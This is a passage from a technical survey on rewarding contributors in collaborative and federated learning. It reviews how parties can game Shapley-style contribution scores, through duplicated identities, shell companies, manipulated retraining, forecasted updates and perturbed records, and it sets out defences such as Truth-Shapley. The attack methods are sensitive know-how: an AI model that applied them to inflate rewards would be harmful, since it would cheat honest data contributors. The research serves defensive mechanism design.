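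Copying also increases a party's reward when datasets overlap only partly, as they do for the three hospitals that share 20 units. If hospital A enters several times, only the first copy to join adds anything. With more copies, the first one tends to join earlier, when A's data add more. With two identities A gets 8.33 instead of 7.67, and with ten it gets 9.48. Han and colleagues prove that copying has this effect whenever returns diminish, meaning that a party never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. As the number of copies grows, the owner's total never falls and approaches the value of its data alone, which is 10 for hospital A.

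Copying may leave a party worse off if the reward is a model instead of money. When hospital C enters twice, each of its identities has a Shapley value of 2.5, while A and B have 7.5 each. If each model's value is proportional to its recipient's Shapley value, C receives two models worth 6.67 each, instead of one worth 12.2. It would gain only if it could combine the two into a model worth more than 12.2.

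### The Banzhaf and leave-one-out values

In the example of two equivalent datasets, an identity adds value only when it joins the empty group. When A has $k$ identities, that is one of $2^k$ possible groups, and the Banzhaf value weights them all equally. Each identity therefore gets $1/2^k$, and A gets $k/2^k$ in total. The leave-one-out value is zero for everyone, because removing one dataset always leaves an equivalent one.

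| A's identities | Shapley: A and B | Banzhaf: A and B | Leave-one-out: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/8 and 1/8 | 0 and 0 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from copying, but the total reward falls from 1 to 3/4 and then to 1/2 as it adds copies. If the mediator scales the rewards up to total 1 again, A's share returns to $k/(k+1)$, because symmetry gives identical entries equal rewards. A can also halve B's reward without lowering its own by entering twice, so the Banzhaf value does not protect B against a competitor that wants to harm it.

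The leave-one-out value resists copying because a party gets no reward for data that another party's data can replace. But two honest hospitals with equivalent data would also get nothing, even if their data were essential to the model.

### Conditions for games with diminishing returns

Which other semivalues resist copying? Let $w_c$ again be a semivalue's total weight on groups of size $c$, and let $w_c^{(k)}$ be the total weight that a party's contributions to these groups get when it enters under $k$ identities. If returns diminish and copies add nothing, Han and colleagues prove that the semivalue is replication-robust if and only if, for every $k$ and every group size $p$,

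$$\sum_{c=0}^{p}w_c^{(k)}\le\sum_{c=0}^{p}w_c$$

The condition means that copying must not increase the total weight on small groups, where a party's contribution is largest. For three parties, the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If one party enters twice, its total weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which breaks the condition at $p=0$. The first copy leaves the Banzhaf weights at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and further copies make them smaller.

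Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weights on small groups in advance. It gives the three hospitals 6, 6 and 3.67 units, so 4.33 of the 20 units go to nobody, even though no hospital has cheated.

Tests of these rules used forest data and two image collections, with three to five honest parties and one that copied its own data. The copying party's share grew under the Shapley value in every test, but the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values resisted the attack. Leave-one-out values depended heavily on chance variation in training.

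### A penalty for similar data

In the market that Agarwal and colleagues designed, companies sell data streams to buyers who need predictions. For example, shops might sell counts of their visitors to a logistics company that forecasts demand. The mediator calculates each stream's Shapley value $\phi_i$ and reduces it according to how similar the stream is to the others:

$$p_i=\phi_i\,\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}(i,j)\Bigr)$$

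The similarity lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only for identical data. With $\lambda=1$, two identical sellers get $1/(2e)$ each, or about 0.18. If one enters twice, its two identities together get $2/(3e^2)$, or about 0.09. Copying roughly halves its income, so a seller that cares only about its own income has no reason to copy. Agarwal and colleagues prove that $\lambda=\ln 2$ is enough to make the rule replication-robust, apart from a small error from estimating the Shapley values.

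With the penalty, the payments no longer add up to the full revenue. In the example, the two honest sellers together receive only 37% of it. Copying also lowers the competitor's payment from 0.18 to 0.05, a larger loss than the copying party itself takes.

### A participation fee

Ohrimenko and colleagues charge every identity for the improvement it gets from the joint model. Each party submits training data and a prediction task for which it wants a model. Let $G_i$ be the accuracy of a model trained on party $i$'s data alone and $G_N$ the accuracy of the joint model. The party pays a fee of $1-G_i$ when it enters, the price of an improvement to perfect accuracy. Its actual improvement is $a_i=G_N-G_i$, so the mediator returns the rest of the fee and keeps $a_i$. These amounts form a pool $a=\sum_j a_j$, of which the party gets a share $\psi_i$. Its net payment is

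$$\psi_i\,a-a_i$$

When all parties have the same task, the shares are Shapley values, scaled to add up to 1, for the utility function

$$v(S)=G_S+\sum_{j\in S}(G_S-G_j)$$

This counts the accuracy of the group's model and the improvement it brings to each member.

The three hospitals' improvements are 10, 10 and 14, which add up to a pool of 34. Hospital A's share is 35%, so it pays 10, receives 11.96 and gains 1.96. If A enters twice, it pays 20 into a pool of 44, gets back 15.58 and loses 4.42. Unlike the similarity penalty, the fee leaves no money undistributed.

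The proof that the fee prevents copying assumes that copies don't change the model, that more data never lower accuracy, and that the datasets complement each other. The last assumption means that a record adds at least as much to a large dataset as to a smaller one contained in it, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Ohrimenko and colleagues point out that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the three hospitals' data overlap, but A still loses by copying.

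In experiments with handwritten digits, Ohrimenko and colleagues had one party submit its data up to five times. When they used accuracy as the utility function, the combined Shapley value of that party's submissions rose at the honest party's expense. With the new utility function, the two parties' values stayed equal. When they added as many as 50 copies of one party's images to the training data, overall accuracy fell only slightly.

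The fee works only if everyone who supplies data also wants a model. That suits a group of hospitals, but not a company that just wants to sell its data.

### A market for regression

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) considers sellers that supply different variables for one regression. For example, a wind farm might buy data on its neighbours' recent output to forecast its own production an hour ahead.

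To value a group of variables, the mediator keeps the trained model and fills in the variables outside the group. One method is to predict the missing values from those in the group. A copy then earns money because it predicts the original well, and the seller again collects $k/(k+1)$. Falconer and colleagues instead draw the missing values from their usual distribution, ignoring the values in the group, so a variable earns money only if the model gives it weight. They define a copy as the original plus random noise. With enough data, the regression gives such a copy no weight, because it contains nothing useful that the original lacks.

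Copying therefore leaves every seller's reward unchanged, a property that Falcon​er and colleagues call strict replication-robustness. The similarity penalty and the Banzhaf value satisfy their weak version, under which a seller who copies data gains nothing but can still reduce what others earn.

Filling in values independently can create combinations that never occur, such as a storm at one wind farm and calm at its neighbour. The model's predictions for these combinations may be meaningless. When variables are closely related and data are scarce, the model's weights and the rewards are also unreliable, although this second problem shrinks as more data arrive. The proof covers models that are linear in their weights. It does not directly apply to hospitals that each supply the same variables for different patients.

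### Near-copies and divided data

A party can add noise to its copies to make them harder to recognise. Han and colleagues show that this achieves little if a near-copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of a group that already contains another near-copy. With $k$ identities, the party then gains at most $k\varepsilon$ more than it would from exact copies. The participation fee does not depend on recognising copies, since each identity pays for its own improvement. The similarity penalty works only if the disguised copies still score as similar.

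Exact copies are harder to handle than noisy ones in Falconer and colleagues' market. Their proof requires some noise in the copy, because a regression has no unique way to divide weight between two identical variables.

A party can also divide its data among several identities without copying anything. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. Suppose A and B hold 2,000 similar records each, and models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 records have utilities of 8, 12, 14 and 15. Each party has a Shapley value of 7.5. If A splits its records equally between two shell companies, B's value falls to 7 and A's two companies receive 8 in total. The paper proves that splitting raises a party's total value on average if the benefit of extra data shrinks more and more slowly, as it does here.

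Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every record and add up the values of each party's records. A then gets 7.5 however it divides its records. The mediator needs the individual records for this, so the remedy doesn't suit federated learning. It also doesn't stop copying, because a copied record gets its own value. Lee and colleagues treat copying as a separate attack.

The Banzhaf value also gives A 7.5 with or without the split. The participation fee makes this split unprofitable. Half of A's records train a worse model than all of them, so each company improves more and pays a higher fee. As a result, A loses 3.7 units instead of breaking even.

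### Grouping copies before valuing them

The more recent *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) looks for copies before calculating any values. It clusters data that appear to have a common origin, replaces duplicates with a single representative, calculates a semivalue for each cluster and divides it among the identities involved.

The test used artificial data from eight parties with 60 records each. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a party that copied its data under false identities earned 1.74 times its honest reward. Clustering reduced this to 0.96, for near-copies as well as exact ones. Clustering did not help when the party split its data three ways without copying, because no record in one part resembled a record in another closely enough to reveal their common owner. The party then earned about 1.6 times its honest reward, and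 only knowing the true owners brought the figure down to 1.

Clustering can also leave the original problem in place. If A and B hold identical data, they share a cluster, and a rule that divides the cluster's payment equally among identities gives A $k/(k+1)$ of it again. Burnat and Davidson point out that the mediator receives the same submissions whether two identical accounts have one owner or two.

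*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses information about which data came first to exclude joining orders in which a copy comes before its source. An exact copy therefore earns nothing, but its owner may still gain. If A enters an original and a copy alongside B's equivalent data, three orders remain, and A's original comes first in two of them. If these orders are equally likely, A collects 2/3 of the reward. The method also lets the mediator weight parties differently, which could correct this, but the mediator would have to know whose weight to reduce.

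### Owners who work together

Hospitals and banks can check each other's legal identity, which makes false identities much harder to create than on an anonymous market. Truthful rules, under which a party expects to do best by submitting its real data, often assume one submission per party, so they also depend on these checks. But identity checks do not stop real owners from sharing data with each other before they join.

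Suppose hospitals B and C secretly exchange their data and each submit the combined dataset, worth 14 units. The sum of their Shapley values rises from 12.33 to 12.67, and hospital A's value falls by the same amount. The sum of their Banzhaf values stays at 12. For any two parties, the Banzhaf value of their merged dataset equals the sum of their separate values, and submitting that dataset twice doesn't increase the total.

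The participation fee does worse here than the Shapley value. Together, B and C originally pay A a net 1.96 units. After the exchange they pay only 0.48, because C already has a much better model when it joins and so pays for a smaller improvement. The similarity penalty would reduce B's and C's rewards for submitting identical data, but it would also leave part of the money unpaid.

### Honest parties with similar data

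Rules that pay little for copies can also pay little for honest data. Under the Banzhaf value, ten honest hospitals with interchangeable data would together receive only 2% of the value of their model. The similarity penalty has the same problem even when the data are only similar. If ten hospitals each have a similarity of 0.5 to the other nine and $\lambda=\ln 2$, each keeps about 4% of its Shapley value. Ohrimenko and colleagues criticise the penalty for this, and their own fee does not depend on similarity.

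In the regression market, an honest seller earns nothing if its variable happens to equal another seller's plus random noise, even though its data would be useful if the other seller left.

Clustering requires a threshold for how similar two records must be to count as copies. When Burnat and Davidson set it too low, clustering merged data from independent parties, and a party that split its data earned 1.84 times its honest reward, compared with 1.60 without clustering. The right threshold also depended on the kind of data. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies, but for news articles the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower.

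No measure of similarity can always distinguish copied data from independent data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different reports can be transformed versions of a single observation. If two laboratories each measure the same molecule and get the same result, they have confirmed each other's work. Their submissions would look no different if one had copied the other's result, so the mediator would need lab records or other evidence of where the data came from.

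## Attacks on the contribution score itself

A party that copies its data exploits the way a reward rule divides credit. A party can also interfere with the measurement the rule relies on. Unlike ordinary poisoning, which is meant to change the model, an attack on the score can leave the joint model as good as before, or even improve it. A mediator that monitors only the model's accuracy would miss such an attack.

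Researchers have found ways to manipulate four methods of measuring contributions, and the attack depends on which method the mediator uses. The mediator may retrain a model for every group of parties, recombine the updates it already has, compare the directions of updates, or estimate how strongly each record influences the model's predictions.

### Helping some groups and hindering others

In federated learning, a mediator that wants to retrain a model for each group of parties has to ask the parties to do the training. Each party therefore helps produce the numbers that determine its own reward. Zheng, Cai and colleagues exploit this in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning*. In their setting, the mediator has already trained the joint model, so nothing a party does during the valuation can affect that model.

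They assume that each party's data consist of several blocks, for example one for each department of a hospital, and that the mediator values every block. A party's value is the sum of the values of its blocks. Any linear rule, including the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values, can be written as a weighted sum of the utilities of groups of blocks:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

The weight $\beta_i(S)$ depends only on the rule and on which blocks are in the group. If the weight is positive, party $i$ gains when the group's model gets better. If it is negative, party $i$ gains when the model gets worse. For the Shapley value, suppose there are $M$ blocks in total, $M_i$ of them owned by party $i$, and that a group contains $s$ blocks, $s_i$ of them from party $i$. For every group except the empty one and the full one,

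$$\beta_i(S)=(s_iM-M_is)\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!}$$

The sign depends only on the first bracket. It is positive if the party supplies a larger share of this group's blocks than of all blocks, and negative if it supplies a smaller share.

The attacker helps the group where its weight is positive, by training on its whole dataset when the mediator asked for only some of the blocks. It hinders the group where its weight is negative, by training on distorted data. The mediator cannot easily detect this because it never sees the data.

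Take the shell company example again, and divide the 2,000 records of each party, A and B, into two blocks of 1,000. One to four blocks give utilities of 8, 12, 14 and 15, and each party's honest Shapley value is 7.5. Now A cheats in the groups that include it:

| Blocks in the group | A's weight | Honest utility | Utility with A cheating | Gain for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of A's (2 groups) | 1/6 | 8 | 12 | 1.33 |
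| One of A's and one of B's (4 groups) | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Both of A's, with at most one of B's (3 groups) | 1/6 | 12 or 14 | Unchanged | 0 |
| One of A's and both of B's (2 groups) | −1/6 | 14 | 12 | 0.67 |
| All four (1 group) | 1/2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the first row, A trains on both of its blocks and the model reaches 12. In the fourth, A makes its own block useless, so the model is only as good as B's two blocks allow. A's value rises to 9.5 and B's falls to 5.5, although the joint model is still worth 15.

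Some linear rules do not divide a fixed total, so under them an attacker could raise its own value and its rivals' values at the same time. Zheng and colleagues assume that a party's reward rises with its own value and falls with the others'. Their attacker therefore interferes with a group only if doing so raises its own value without raising the other parties' values overall.

### Results of the overvaluation attack

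Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks with tabular data (bank marketing and apartment rents), three with images and two with text. They divided 8,000 training records into 9 to 11 blocks, distributed the blocks among three parties with dissimilar data, and picked one party at random as the attacker. They ran each task 15 times with each of three kinds of federated learning, for a total of 315 runs. The parties send model parameters in the first kind, numerical summaries of their records in the second, and predictions on a shared dataset in the third.

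Each percentage below is the change divided by the average of the old and new values. A doubling is therefore a 67% rise, and a 77% rise means growing to about 2.25 times the old value.

| Rule | Attacker's value, average change | Range over the 21 settings | Other parties' total, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | +77% | +48% to +120% | −90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | +6.5% to +187% | 0% |
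| Beta Shapley | +85% | +43% to +147% | −35% |
| Banzhaf | +51% | +21% to +104% | −71% |

Beta Shapley, as used here, is a semivalue that gives small groups more weight. The Banzhaf value was the most robust on average but still did poorly, and the other parties lost nearly as much under it as under the Shapley value.

The zero for leave-one-out follows from its definition. When the mediator removes one of the attacker's blocks and retrains, the attacker spoils the retraining with its remaining data, which makes the missing block look indispensable. The attacker has no reason to interfere when the mediator removes another party's block, so the other parties' values stay the same. They still lose money if the mediator divides a fixed sum in proportion to the values.

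The attack can harm later models, because a mediator may use the values to decide which blocks to keep for the next round of training, and inflated values lead it to keep the wrong ones. When the mediator kept all blocks with above-average Shapley values, the attack lowered the resulting model's performance by 8.3% on average and by 38.7% in the worst case, a task of sorting questions by topic.

A mediator that holds the data can prevent these attacks by retraining the models itself. In federated learning, the mediator has to tell each party which blocks to use, even if it tries to hide which group it is currently training. Zheng and colleagues argue that the attacker can then work with its average weight over all the groups that fit this request.

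Hiding the group from A would weaken the attack in the example but not stop it. Suppose the mediator asks A for one block. The group may contain none, one or both of B's blocks, and A's weights for the four possible groups are 1/6, 0, 0 and −1/6. These average zero, so A can't tell from the weights alone whether to help or hinder the group. A can still gain by always using both of its blocks. The extra data raise the smallest group's utility by 4 and the largest group's by only 1, so A gains a total of 1.0 instead of 2.0. The attack fails against Truth-Shapley, which Zheng and colleagues designed to resist it.

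### Forecasting the average

Many mediators avoid retraining because it takes a lot of computation. A score that takes less computation compares the direction of a party's update with that of the combined update, assuming that a party whose update points the same way has contributed to the result. Xu, Jiang and colleagues attacked this kind of score in 2024 with a method called ACE. The attacker predicts the next joint model and sends an update based on the prediction, so it does not need good training data. Pejo and colleagues describe ACE as the first attack designed to inflate a contribution score.

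If a party's contribution score is the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update, a party without useful data can score well by predicting the average of the others' updates. For example, two honest hospitals send the updates $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and a third party without useful data correctly predicts their average and sends $(1,0)$. The combined update is $(1,0)$ with or without the third party. Each hospital scores 0.71 and the third party scores 1, even though the hospitals' data produced the result.

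Would a score based on marginal contributions do better? Suppose $(1,0)$ is the ideal update and the utility of an update is 1 minus its squared distance from the ideal. Making no change at all then has a utility of 0. If the mediator averages the updates in each group and tests the result, it gets these utilities:

| Group | Average update | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One honest hospital | $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$ | 0 |
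| Both honest hospitals | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Third party alone | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Third party and one hospital | $(1,0.5)$ or $(1,-0.5)$ | 0.75 |
| All three | $(1,0)$ | 1 |

The third party's leave-one-out value is 0, which is correct, and each hospital's is 0.25. But the Shapley value gives the third party 0.58 and each hospital only 0.21, because a good forecast of the average adds a lot of value to the small groups. The error arises because the mediator tested recombined updates as if each party had produced its own independently, not because of the Shapley formula.

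A real attacker would have to base its forecast on the joint models it received in earlier rounds, so the forecast would be less accurate than in this example. Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures against ACE and found none adequate.

### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

Pejo and colleagues tested whether a party could also manipulate scores based on marginal contributions. They simulated five parties and scored them with the leave-one-out value and with GTG-Shapley, an approximation that tests combinations of the updates from each round and samples only some of the joining orders. The mediator combined the updates by federated averaging. They ran every test ten times, with similar data for every party and again with dissimilar data.

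Pejo and colleagues assume an attacker that knows how the mediator calculates the scores, has access to the validation set, and sees the other parties' updates before it sends its own. They call this a hypothetical worst case but suggest two ways it could happen. One of the parties may host the server, in which case the others might verify only the calculation of the scores. Or a party may intercept the updates with help from the network provider.

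In the first attack, self-improvement, the attacker searches for the update that maximises its own score. They tested it on census data. When the attacker did this throughout training, its scores rose as follows:

| Parties' data | Score | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | GTG-Shapley | 0.0044 | 236% |
| Similar | Leave-one-out | 0.0037 | 2,120% |
| Dissimilar | GTG-Shapley | 0.020 | 39% |
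| Dissimilar | Leave-one-out | 0.0078 | 3,862% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large because the honest scores were close to zero. With similar data, the two scores rose by almost the same amount. But if the mediator divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, relative changes are what matter.

This attack lowers the joint model's measured loss, because the update that improves the model most on the validation set earns the highest score. Pejo and colleagues question whether it should count as malicious, and argue that the attacker deserves its higher score under the measure that everybody agreed on. That argument is weak if the improvement comes from the validation records. The mediator already had those records and could have trained on them, so the attacker has added nothing of its own. A model fitted to them may also do no better on new patients. The mediator could check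 for this by calculating the final scores on a second validation set that no party has seen.

The second attack, targeted decrease, lowers the score of one chosen rival. The attacker looks for an update that minimises the rival's score while keeping the change in the joint model's loss below a limit. This attack needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set, whereas self-improvement needed the whole set.

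This attack worked best when the parties' data differed, because it is hard to hurt only one party if all of them send similar updates. On the census data, the rival's GTG-Shapley score changed by 0.002 with similar data and by 0.053 with dissimilar data, more than twice what an attacker gained by self-improvement in the same setting. On pictures of clothes, a harder task, the changes were 1.08 with similar data and 1.44 with dissimilar data, though the first varied greatly from run to run.

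Targeted decrease also lowers the attacker's own score, which fell by more than the rival's in every setting. The limit on the loss applies to a single round, and when the attacker repeated the attack over many rounds, the joint model deteriorated enough for simple monitoring to detect it. A strategic party that only wants a larger reward would have no reason to use this attack. A company might use it if a low score could get its competitor expelled from the group, and a malicious party might accept a lower score to harm others. The other honest parties could benefit, since their GTG-Shapley scores often rose when the rival's fell.

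### Records that look influential

A mediator with thousands of contributors can't retrain a model for every group, so it may estimate the influence of single records. Methods for this are called data attribution. One simple version compares two gradients, which are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase its loss on a record:

$$\tau(z,v)=\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(v)$$

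Here $z$ is a training record, $v$ is a validation record and $\ell$ is the loss. The influence $\tau$ is large if learning from $z$ improves the model's prediction for $v$.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which a developer updates its model regularly and buys training data each time. For every validation record, the developer pays a fixed amount to the owners of the 100 most influential training records. The attacker can make only small changes to real records, because larger changes would be easy to spot. It does not see the other contributors' data, the validation set or anybody's influence scores.

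The Shadow Attack assumes that the attacker knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains its models. The attacker trains imitations of the developer's model and adjusts its own records until they strongly influence the imitations. The Outlier Attack requires only query access to the developer's previous model. It exploits attribution methods' tendency to treat unusual records as influential. The attacker slightly alters a record, but not its label, so that the previous model becomes less confident of the correct label.

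The formula above suggests why this works. In a simple classifier, the gradient for a record grows in proportion to the gap between 100% and the model's confidence in the correct label. A record with 50% confidence therefore has a gradient 50 times as large as one with 99% confidence, and 50 times the influence if the two gradients point in the same direction.

In the image tests, the developer already had 10,000 records and bought another 1,000, including 100 from the attacker. The text test used works of Shakespeare, and the attacker supplied 20 of the 6,274 passages. The table gives the attacker's share of all payments.

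| Task | Original records | After the Shadow Attack | After the Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple classifier | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Digits, neural network | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| Photographs, neural network | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% |
| Text, small language model | 0.35% | Not tested | 0.92% |

Random changes of the same size hardly affected the payments for digits and raised the share for photographs only from 0.95% to 1.25%. The attacks therefore depend on choosing the changes well. The Shadow Attack also worked when the attacker imitated the developer's model with a smaller network, which raised the attacker's share to 1.96%.

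The attacks rely on similarity between one update of the model and the next. Studying last year's model helps an attacker little if the developer has since replaced most of the data or the entire validation set. If hospitals train a model together only once, an attacker has no earlier model to study.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes a more recent attack, in which a party adds small batches of artificial records during ordinary distributed training. The attack exploits differences in which labels the parties' data cover and weaknesses in the methods that evaluate contributions. It raised the party's measured value substantially without making the joint model worse. It does not need an earlier model and, unlike the attack of Zheng and colleagues, does not have to wait for a separate round of retraining.

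### Free riders

A free rider joins federated learning to get the joint model or a share of the reward, but does no useful work. It saves the cost of collecting data and training on them. The MELLODDY companies that contributed little data were not free riders, because they trained on their own real data.

The simplest free rider returns the model unchanged. Suppose four honest hospitals each propose to increase a parameter by 1, which is the ideal change, and a fifth proposes no change. If all five have equal weight, the parameter increases by only 0.8. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, it is 0.04 with the free rider and 0 without it, so the free rider's leave-one-out value is −0.04.

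A single round's score can also favour the free rider. If the honest hospitals overshoot and propose 1.25 each, the fifth hospital's inaction lowers the average to exactly 1 and gives it a leave-one-out value of about 0.06. The mediator can reduce the effect of such accidents by averaging scores over many rounds, as long as the honest hospitals don't overshoot every time.

Federated averaging weights each party by its number of records, and the mediator may have to rely on the party to report that number. A false number can affect a score that compares the direction of a party's update with that of the combined update, because a party with more weight pulls the combined update towards its own. When Pejo and colleagues tested such a score on honest parties with different amounts of data, the scores closely followed the amounts. The party with 51% of the data received 56% of the total score,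 and the one with 6% received 5%. A party that exaggerated its number of records might raise its score in the same way.

A free rider that sends a forecast of the next joint model is much harder to recognise than one that returns the old model. If the forecast is good, the free rider looks like an excellent contributor, as in ACE. Making the forecast takes work, but it adds no information from new patients or customers.

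### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What it has to know | Effect on the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Its part in the retraining for the valuation | Which of its blocks the mediator wants, and preferably the whole group | None |
| ACE | Its updates | Enough about earlier joint models to predict the next one | Can be beneficial |
| Self-improvement | Its updates | The score's formula, the validation set and the other parties' updates | Lower loss on the validation set |
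| Targeted decrease | Its updates | The score's formula, 1–3% of the validation set and the other parties' updates | Small at first, severe if repeated |
| Shadow Attack | Small changes to its records | The kind of data and the training method | Not the aim |
| Outlier Attack | Small changes to its records | The previous model's predictions | Not the aim |
| Simple free riding | Its updates | Nothing beyond the current model | Usually slower learning |

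Keeping the validation set secret would stop the form of self-improvement that Pejo and colleagues tested. It would not stop overvaluation, because that attacker only has to make a group's model better or worse, which it can do without knowing the validation set. Secure aggregation would hide the other parties' updates from an attacker, but it would also hide them from the mediator, which needs them to compute most scores.

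Overvaluation requires less inside knowledge than the other attacks on Shapley values, but it only works if the mediator asks the parties to retrain. With 11 blocks, retraining covers 2,047 groups. A mediator that tests combinations of existing updates avoids both the retraining and the attack, but a party that can predict the average may then get credit for other parties' data.

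## Reward rules that tolerate noise and rules that make honesty pay

Researchers call a reward rule robust for three reasons. It may rank the parties in the same order when random errors affect the measured utilities. It may ensure that a strategic party gains nothing by misreporting. Or it may limit the harm that a malicious party can do. A mediator that picks a rule for one of these properties may not get the others.

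### Random errors in the utility

Neural networks usually start from random parameters and train on the records in random order, so two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy. Any data value calculated from that accuracy therefore contains some error. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) shows that this error can be larger than the values themselves. Wang and Jia valued the same photographs five times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

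To explain the difference, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. Suppose party $i$ is more useful than party $j$: at every group size, adding $i$ instead of $j$ gives a utility that is higher by at least $\tau$ on average. Errors turn the true utilities $v$ into measured ones $\hat v$, and their total size is

$$\lVert\hat v-v\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}$$

The safety margin is the smallest total error that can reverse the order of such a pair. Compared with the leave-one-out margin, those of the Shapley and Banzhaf values are larger by the factors

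$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}1/\binom{n-2}{k}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{\,n/2-1}$$

Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

| Parties | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |

The smallest error that reverses the order of two parties is mainly in the utilities of the groups with the largest weights. Leave-one-out compares two parties using only two utilities, so errors in those two are enough to reverse their order. The Banzhaf value weights all groups equally, so no group's error matters more than another's. With three hospitals, however, the Shapley value is just as stable, and with ten companies the Banzhaf value's advantage is less than threefold.

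A more stable ranking isn't always more accurate. Wang and Jia also flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and used the values to look for the flipped labels. The Banzhaf value found them better than the Shapley value in eight datasets, worse in four, and equally well in one. In the later benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, the Banzhaf value did no better than guessing.

### Stability does not make honesty pay

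Random errors partly cancel out, but a dishonest party can push every error in the direction that suits it. Suppose hospital A is more useful than hospital B by exactly $\tau$ at every group size, and B raises the utility of every group it joins without A by $\tau$. The two hospitals then have equal values under every semivalue, including the Banzhaf value, because the gap between two parties' semivalues is a weighted average of their differences at each group size, and B has reduced all of these differences to zero. The Banzhaf value's equal weighting of groups helps only against an attacker that can distort just a few of them.

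Wang and Jia point out that their guarantee covers errors from any source, even deliberate attacks. But it holds only while the total error stays below the margin. It also protects only the parties' ranking, not the amounts they are paid, so an attacker that already ranks first can inflate its payment without changing the ranking.

In the overvaluation attack, a party helps some groups and hinders others while the mediator retrains models. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on apartment rent data in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*. It raised the attacker's Shapley value by 139% and Banzhaf value by 348%.

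### Truth-Shapley

Zheng and colleagues also worked out which linear rules the attack cannot exploit. The answer depends on $\beta_i(S)$, the weight of group $S$'s utility in party $i$'s value. Consider every group that includes some of party $i$'s data, except the full group, whose model the parties have already trained. Zheng and colleagues prove that honesty is party $i$'s best strategy if and only if the weights meet two conditions:

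- If the group contains all of party $i$'s blocks, $\beta_i(S)$ is not negative and the other parties' total weight is not positive.
- If the group contains only some of party $i$'s blocks, both weights are zero.

A party has reason to make the model as good as it can when the mediator asks for all of its data. If the mediator asks for only some blocks, the party could cheat, so the result must not affect anyone's total earnings.

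Truth-Shapley meets these conditions by calculating Shapley values in two stages. It first treats each party's dataset as a single unit and calculates a Shapley value for each party. It then divides that value among the party's blocks with a second Shapley calculation, in which the utility of a set of blocks is the value the party would receive in the first stage if it owned only those blocks.

In the earlier example, parties A and B have two blocks each, and one to four blocks have utilities of 8, 12, 14 and 15. Each party's data are worth 12 alone and add 3 to the other's, so each party gets the average, 7.5. With only one block, A would have received the average of 8 and 2, which is 5. A's second block therefore adds 2.5, and each of its blocks gets the average of 5 and 2.5, or 3.75. If A cheats when the mediator asks for one block, it can change how its reward is divided between its blocks,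 but the total stays at 7.5. The overvaluation attack had raised A's ordinary Shapley value to 9.5.

The method also needs fewer models. With three parties and four blocks each, it uses 175 groups, whereas the ordinary Shapley value for blocks uses 4,095.

Truth-Shapley keeps symmetry between parties and between blocks of the same party, but not between blocks of different parties. In an example where party A has one block and party B has two, all equally useful, the ordinary Shapley value gives every block 4.67. Truth-Shapley gives A's block 5 and each of B's blocks 4.5.

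B could therefore raise its total from 9 to 9.33 by registering each block under a separate company. To counter such shell companies, Lee and colleagues valued every record separately and added up the results. However, the overvaluation attack exploits this kind of sum when the parties do the retraining. A federated learning mediator that can't verify who owns the data has to choose which of the two attacks to prevent.

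The proof assumes that each party believes submitting its full dataset gives the highest expected utility. Zheng and colleagues justify this by noting that the party has already used these data to train the joint model and wants that model to do well. The assumption fails if a party knows the validation set and can trim its data to fit. Truth-Shapley also doesn't ensure that the original data are real, because it only gives a party a reason to use the same data in the valuation as in training. A party that trained on false data can submit them again.

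In 90 test runs, the attack left every party's Truth-Shapley value unchanged, as its definition guarantees. In a comparison without an attack, the mediator kept the four most valuable of the 12 blocks of apartment data. The resulting model scored 91.2% with Truth-Shapley, 91.1% with the Shapley value and 93.3% with the Banzhaf value. Truth-Shapley therefore sacrifices little performance in ordinary use, although the Banzhaf value chose better blocks in this case.

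### Paying for predictions of secret data

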